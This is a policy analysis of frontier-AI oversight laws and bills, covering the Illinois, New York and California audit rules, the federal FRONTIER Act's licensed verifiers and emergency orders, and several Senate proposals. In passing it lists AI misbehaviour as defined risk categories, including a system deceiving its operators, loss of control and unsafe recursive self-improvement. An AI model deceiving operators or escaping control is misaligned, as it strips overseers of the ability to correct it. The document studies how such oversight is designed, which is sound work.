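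The audit provisions do not require a company to withdraw its model, stop training or pass a second audit if it fails the first. The Attorney General can sue over the violations the auditor found. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Levi and colleagues list failure to obtain the audit among the violations. Injured people cannot sue under the act, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law also bars such suits.

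The main consequence of an unfavorable report may therefore be publicity. Customers, investors and journalists would learn from an outsider that a company had broken its safety commitments, unless the redactions removed the important parts.

### California's two auditor laws

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns expert bodies that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets rules for people who audit compliance with state law. Both apply to AI systems in general, not just to frontier models.

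SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor the agency has recognized for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must consider a candidate's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also set procedures for suspending an IVO. To help identify standards, it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and funding.

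Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it a "landmark law" in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Companies need some other reason to pay for one, and the bill originally offered them legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified. Another early version, in the history published as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless an injured person showed otherwise.

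The final law contains neither protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it was superficial or that the company ignored its findings. This removes the danger that a lenient certifier could shield a careless company from paying damages, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits. They might still do so to reassure customers or insurers.

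AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law from 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and describe its services, credentials and methods. It does not have to pass an examination, and the registry must include a statement that California does not endorse the auditors listed.

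Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must keep records for 10 years. They must give the client a report and state in it whether the client followed its own safety protocols, if those are within the audit's scope. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, but must first give it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their professional standards.

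Like SB 813, AB 1405 does not require any company to be audited, and it gives no protection in court to companies that choose an audit. The registry rules would therefore apply to an audit of a frontier developer's compliance with SB 53 only if the developer hired the auditor voluntarily.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, while an adequacy audit checks whether the plan is good enough. If a company promises in its plan to spend two days testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a compliance auditor looks for records showing that it ran two days of tests. An adequacy auditor asks whether two days of those tests would reveal the danger, and whether the company's safeguards would contain it.

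| Law | Must a large frontier developer hire an auditor? | Did it follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No auditor required | No auditor required |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No auditor required | No auditor required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, where within the scope of an audit | Not required |
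| California SB 813 | No | Optional | Possible, if a developer hires an IVO to assess its risks |

Because the Illinois law sets no minimum standard for how good a framework must be, a company that promises demanding tests and misses one may get a worse audit report than a company that promises very little and does all of it. This strengthens the incentive, already present in SB 53, to write vague frameworks. The audit could still reveal some weak safeguards, because it also covers the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. For example, if a company praised a safeguard after its own tests showed it failing, an auditor who discovered this could report it.

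A compliance audit is still useful, because an auditor with access to internal records can discover that the company skipped a test it claimed to have run. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification. That is accurate for the company's conduct, but the law does not require anyone to verify that the resulting model is safe.

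An earlier version of California's SB 813 came closer to setting standards for both kinds of audit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its proposed commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The final law dropped the commission and mostly sets rules for the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would assess adequacy as well as compliance.

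### Are there enough independent auditors?

Opponents argue that legislators are relying on a profession that barely exists. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The same criticism could apply to Illinois's law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If Bennett is right, those standards contain little about frontier AI.

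The delay until 2028 partly answers this objection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says it gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. A legal requirement also creates paying customers, which gives people a reason to train as auditors and agree on methods. Without customers, the profession might never develop the standards that opponents want to see first. The work may also be getting harder, which is another reason not to wait. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behavior is harder to explain.

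The lack of standards is a bigger problem for adequacy audits than for compliance audits. Auditors don't need a settled theory of AI safety to check whether a company ran a promised test or restricted access to its model weights. Judging whether a safeguard would stop a determined terrorist requires much more expertise, and competent auditors might disagree. This is a good reason to start with compliance, as Illinois has, though it postpones the more important question of whether the safeguards are adequate.

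Opponents can also point out that the companies choose and pay their auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they examine. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction.

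The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supports AB 1405, replied to the critics by comparing AI audits with financial ones. According to Citizen Portal, he said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Companies also pay for their financial audits, and investors still find them valuable. But financial auditing also shows why auditors need supervision. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Illinois has no such board and does not license its AI auditors. If an auditor does a poor job, the Attorney General may have to detect this from a report the company has redacted.

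## The FRONTIER Act: federal audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would have the U.S. Department of Commerce license and supervise the organizations that assess the largest developers. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors but does not license or inspect the auditors. The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by LawAI, a think tank on AI law. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to support such a bill.

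### Three tiers of developer

The House text defines frontier developers using the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds duties based on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report at each release; report incidents |
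| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | The duties above, plus a framework, a yearly compliance audit, summaries of risk from internal use, and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The duties above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company and its affiliates must together meet both thresholds to enter a tier. The "large" tier would include some well-funded companies that California treats as small, because its threshold of $50 million over three years is far lower than California's $500 million in one year. But a start-up that had spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a framework or hire an auditor, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

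Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The bill lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so a developer would have to report the theft of its model weights or the loss of control of a model even if no one had been hurt.

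The ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in a release report. A misleading press release would not violate it. The fines are heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that published a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports can sue too, but their cases pause if the U.S. Attorney General sues over the same violations.

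Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, starting a year after enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks and would have to review them every year. SB 53 has no such minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would largely determine how demanding the requirements are.

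Each year, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with its framework, on terms similar to those in Illinois. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no federal license. Every three months, or on another schedule that Commerce accepts, the developer must also send Commerce a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Finally, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. If the developer is a private company, the statement must name anyone who owns at least 5% of it. The bill gives Commerce no power to reject a filing because the developer's models are dangerous, so this is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one. A developer that ignores the requirement faces a fine of $10,000 a day.

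### How a licensed verifier would work

Very large developers must hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess their risk controls. An organization that wants a license must send the Under Secretary a plan that describes the tests and measurements it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check corrections, and its staff's technical qualifications.

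Before granting the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The second finding would be hard to make honestly, because an IVO that discovers a weak safeguard cannot force the company to fix it, and no known method detects every dangerous capability.

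A strict official might conclude that no applicant qualified, and so might an official who disliked the program. If Commerce never licensed an IVO, companies would never have to hire one, because that duty begins one year after Commerce first licenses an IVO with room for clients. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a license. If Commerce took the full 180 days and licensed an IVO the next day, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment.

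Once hired, the IVO has a right to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company can impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must disclose any significant limit on its access. The assessment covers models that the company uses internally as well as those it releases. It follows a fixed cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections.
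2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within 7 more days, the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary its own report, which summarizes the main findings and includes the IVO's opinion. By then it must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

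The IVO sends its findings directly to the government, so the company cannot withhold an unfavorable report. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can see the unredacted version on request, which is an improvement on Illinois's approach. If officials think the company removed too much from the public copy, the Under Secretary reviews the redactions.

If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check another IVO's results. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

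The bill is less clear about what happens when an IVO finds a company's controls inadequate but the danger is not imminent. It does not expressly require the company to make the recommended corrections, and the fines it lists are for violations such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts. Commerce must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that requirement, but a company could argue that Congress would have put such an important rule in the statute. As the text stands, a developer could apparently receive a failing assessment, reply on time that it disagreed, and keep selling the model.

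### Competing verifiers and their immunity

Supporters like that the bill does not write technical standards into law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He argues that licensed verifiers can adapt as models and safety practices change. A statute that required a particular test for biological weapons knowledge, for example, might still require that test years after developers had learned to pass it without making their models safer.

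Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects competition to push IVOs to improve their methods and the government to revoke the licenses of those whose work proves unreliable. But developers choose their own IVOs, as they do their auditors in Illinois, so competition may also reward leniency. The bill bans fees that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to Commerce.

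The threat of losing a license discourages leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable risk controls, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. However, catastrophes are rare, and a lenient IVO could work for years before an accident exposed it. The government would therefore need to use its power to order repeat assessments and have staff who could recognize a poor one. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

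Injured people would have little legal recourse against a careless IVO. If a catastrophic risk from a model materializes, any IVO that held a license when it assessed the model would be immune under federal and state law from lawsuits over the resulting losses. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Roughly, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very great risk.

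Suppose an IVO carelessly overlooks a flaw, and the model then destroys $5 billion worth of business records in a cyberattack. The businesses could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied, because the exception does not cover property. If the attack also shut down hospitals and patients died, their families could sue, but they would have to prove more than carelessness. They also could not demand the IVO's internal documents, which often contain evidence of intent, until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

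Without the immunity, an IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face claims for billions after a disaster. Few organizations would accept that risk, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But Congress could have kept some financial penalty for negligence by capping an IVO's damages or requiring it to carry a fixed amount of insurance. Section 5 of the bill sets fines only for developers, so the main penalty left for an IVO is losing its license. The immunity does not extend to the developer.

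### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

IVOs must judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and its only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 50 a year. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily, while at 1 in 20 it is $50 billion and the model fails.

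An IVO would therefore have to know whether the chance was above or below 2%, and there is no good way to find out. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many thousands of fires, but no AI model has yet caused a trillion-dollar loss. Tests can show that a model can help make a weapon, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people will try, how many will get past the safeguards, and how many will succeed. AP reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That is an informed guess about the whole technology, and an IVO could not use it to determine whether one model's risk is 0.1% or 5%.

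Estimates of the benefits would be uncertain too. The developer has the best information about who will use the model and what they will pay, and a high estimate would help it. The bill does not specify whether to measure the benefits relative to having no such model or to using the next best one. If a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good, the extra benefit of a new one could be a small fraction of the total. Commerce could settle such questions when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, and the IVO would propose its own methods in its license application. The final estimate would still depend on the developer's data and the IVO's judgment.

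The test would have problems even if the estimates were perfect. It allows more danger as a model becomes more useful, so the model with a 1-in-20 chance of a trillion-dollar loss would pass if its yearly benefits were $60 billion. It also weighs lives against money. If an IVO valued a life at $10 million, a little below the figures federal agencies use, $20 billion of yearly benefits would offset 2,000 expected deaths a year, even if the people who died received none of the benefits.

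The test also doesn't require a company to take cheap precautions once it has passed. In the first example, the expected loss is $1 billion. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $500 million on average, and a careful company would install it. But the benefits already outweigh the risk without the safeguard, so the definition is satisfied.

Expected values are also a poor guide to losses from which a society can't recover. A company can accept many small gambles because its gains and losses even out over time, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be no later gains. The test considers one model at a time, so ten models that each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year might all pass, though their combined chance would be about 1 in 100.

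There is still a reasonable case for counting benefits. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably forbid every frontier model, including those that help researchers find medicines or fix security flaws. Unlike SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable" risk, the FRONTIER Act's test at least specifies what an IVO must weigh. It also requires the IVO only to take probability and size "into consideration", so the IVO can give the worst outcomes extra weight. The more serious objection is that two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model under this definition, and the company would choose which one to hire.

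### How the Secretary could stop a model

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This applies to developers in all three tiers. An order can be narrow, for example banning only one use or cutting off one group of customers until the company adds a safeguard. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs.

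The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must warn the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary, who issued the order, also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

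A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional order expires, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing and would have a decision by 10 April. The Secretary would then have until 15 April to issue a final order, which could last until mid-July without renewal.

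The company can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the imminent risk is gone. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but does not have to publish provisional ones.

No court can block a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, unless the company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the company apparently could never challenge those facts in court. Once the Secretary issues a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington,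 D.C. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not simply because the judge disagrees with it.

Disobeying an order can bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation. Each day again counts as a separate violation, so ignoring an order for its full 45 days could cost $450 million. People who willfully violate an order, or direct others to, face up to 10 years in prison, which may concern executives more than the fines.

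### Is the emergency power too broad or too weak?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. A Secretary who read the definition literally could suspend almost any model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. A court might read the definition more narrowly, since Congress presumably chose the word "imminent" for a reason, but it could not do so until there was a final order.

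This matters because the Secretary is a political appointee who may have reasons to favor or punish particular companies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (October 2026) reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. In June, the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

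But the June suspension also shows why a company might welcome Section 8. The federal government can already pressure developers using powers that Congress did not design for frontier AI. LawAI describes some of these powers as legally questionable and objects that they give the affected company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an order that did not follow the procedure. However, an administration could try to avoid these limits by claiming to restrict the model for a different reason.

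The draft bill Anthropic has offered Congress would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA. This would make it harder for a Secretary to misuse the power, and it need not be much slower, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge would have to evaluate highly technical evidence very quickly, and might hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

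A Secretary might also do too little, because nothing in Section 8 requires an order, even after an IVO refers an imminent risk. AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and a Secretary who shared that view could ignore the referral. An order would also do little about a model whose weights were already public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

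### From the June draft to the November summary

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they described it as the start of a conversation and asked for comments. Much of the draft concerned schools, research and employment. The July bill kept only the part on frontier AI and changed it considerably from the version described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

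| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Two tiers, based on revenue and spending |
| Who licenses IVOs | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests AI models | The new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Money for the work | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Registration fees only |
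| Who checks compliance | A licensed IVO | Any qualified outside auditor |
| Who must have an IVO judge adequacy | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation | No protection |
| Emergency orders | Not in the summary | Yes |

The emergency power and faster incident reports make the July bill stronger than the draft, but the other changes mostly weaken it. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted that the June draft would dramatically expand on Illinois's audit requirement by having licensed IVOs audit large developers twice a year. The July bill reserves IVOs for a smaller group. The lack of a budget is a particular concern, because Commerce would need people who understand frontier models well enough to write the rules,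 judge the applicants and review the reports. The registration fees are meant to cover only the register, and Congress may or may not provide money in a separate spending bill.

The loss of the whistleblower section could also make the audits less effective, because an IVO sees the records a company keeps and an employee may know about a test the company never recorded. Under the June draft, an employee fired for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law could have gotten the job back. Another bipartisan bill, the American Leadership in AI Act from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast.

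Much of the early criticism concerned the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call (2026) that it "falls short" of what would justify preemption. The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting but removed the time limit. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She has not yet published the bill text, so it is unclear whether the revision would also require companies to follow an IVO's recommendations or change the immunity.

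### Status and prospects

The FRONTIER Act began with six sponsors, three from each party. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. As of 4 December 2026, neither House committee that received the bill appears to have voted on it. In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

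Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain. House Democrats also have to decide who will handle AI, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place.

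## Senate proposals: government testing and a duty of care

The FRONTIER Act would leave most checking of frontier models to private organizations that the developers choose and pay. Several senators want government employees to test the models. Their proposals differ most on what happens if officials find something dangerous, and two would let the developer release the model anyway.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

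Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI systems. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified work and very large computers.

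The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. It counts anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system as a developer. The duties begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

Developers must take part in the program and give the department what it asks for, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that has not done so may not sell the system, publish its weights or give outsiders access to it. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

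The department would try to break each system's safeguards using methods at least as good as those it expects real attackers to use. It would also arrange outside assessments where feasible and give the developer a report on the risks it found. The tests are meant to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a much broader term than California's "catastrophic risk". Adverse AI incidents include deception of the system's operators and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labor markets, which would be hard to measure in a laboratory.

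"Loss of control" is also broad, since it includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. Here the loose definition mainly threatens the quality of the data, because nearly every system would have a high rate of "incidents". It would be a serious flaw in a law that punished companies for incidents.

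The bill doesn't require systems to pass the tests, so a developer that has joined the program and supplied what the department requested can release a system that did badly in every one. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) disagreed, arguing that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties was already regulation in practice and was certain to grow.

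The bill would require the department to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, drawing on the test results. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to automatically monitor the use of AI chips and cloud computing. The program must also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The department would update the plan every year for the life of the program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

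If the department took the full 90 days to open the program, it would have about nine months of results before the first plan was due. Chemical Facility Security News notes that the bill provides no new money. The bill also has no rules on how the department must protect the model weights it collects, which foreign spies would want as much in a government laboratory as they do at the company.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it.

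### The draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

In September 2026, three senators with more control over the Senate's agenda were negotiating their own bill: Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and advocacy groups had already commented on the draft, which the senators had not made public.

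The senators described the draft only in general terms. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said in a statement that developers would have to "work with government experts to verify and test models". Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead in AI.

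According to an unnamed Senate aide and an unnamed lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators were considering a duty of care. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

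Reuters also reported that the senators were debating a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, and that a company could challenge the government's decision in court. It is unclear whether officials would need a judge's permission before blocking a model. If they did, the model would stay on the market until they had presented their evidence. If they could act first and defend the decision later, the company would lose sales while it waited for a hearing, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A second aide and lobbyist said the part of the bill on courts would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

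Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who was reviewing the bill, gave a less ambitious account of it on the record. He told Reuters, in an interview The Straits Times published as *"I'm not a doomer"*, that much of the bill focused on disclosing incidents after they happened. He may have been looking at a different version, or the testing powers may still have been only ideas under discussion.

People who spoke to Gold on 10 September thought that the senators might introduce the bill the following week and that no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told them that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in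 the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. No text of the draft appears to have become public by 4 December 2026.

### Warner's bills and the voluntary federal reviews

While those talks were stalling, Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He had introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Warner told Reuters that month that "a set of safety protocols" was all Congress could get done in the short term, and suggested Britain's protocols as a possible template.

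On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but fails if any senator objects. According to Warner's office, Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and the episode does not show how many senators would support it.

Warner had introduced a separate testing bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and protecting government systems, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Access would have to include the weights and the software needed to run the model.

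This bill covers any model that performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It has no computing threshold, so it would include a small model specialized in designing toxins, which the 10^26 test misses. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop a process for deciding which capabilities qualify, and developers could contest the need to register a model.

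The NSA would also open a secure test site where, for example, a power company could see how a new model affected its systems before criminals could use it. The agency would then give the developer nonbinding security guidance. A developer that failed to give the NSA access in time would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. It could avoid prosecution by withdrawing the model and granting access within seven days of a warning.

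King & Spalding, a law firm, contrasts this compulsory access with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary program in which companies can let the government test a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. In early August the administration said it had finished the program's framework, but did not reveal its contents or when companies would begin using it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

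Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration that month to ask how the reviews would work, and complained of unpredictable decisions and opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Secret criteria are a problem even in a voluntary program, because a company can't prepare for tests it doesn't know about and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike. A company might also doubt how voluntary the program was after the forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

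### What Cantwell and Grassley would add

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026 that goes further than Warner's July bill. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model.

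Continuous testing matters because a model's risk can change after release, for example when users bypass its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Cantwell would also require developers to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), as Crowell & Moring notes. These reports could come before anyone was hurt, whereas most incidents reportable under SB 53 must involve actual harm. The framework is an outline rather than a bill, so it doesn't yet specify penalties or deadlines. It may still become influential, because Cantwell could chair the committee again in January.

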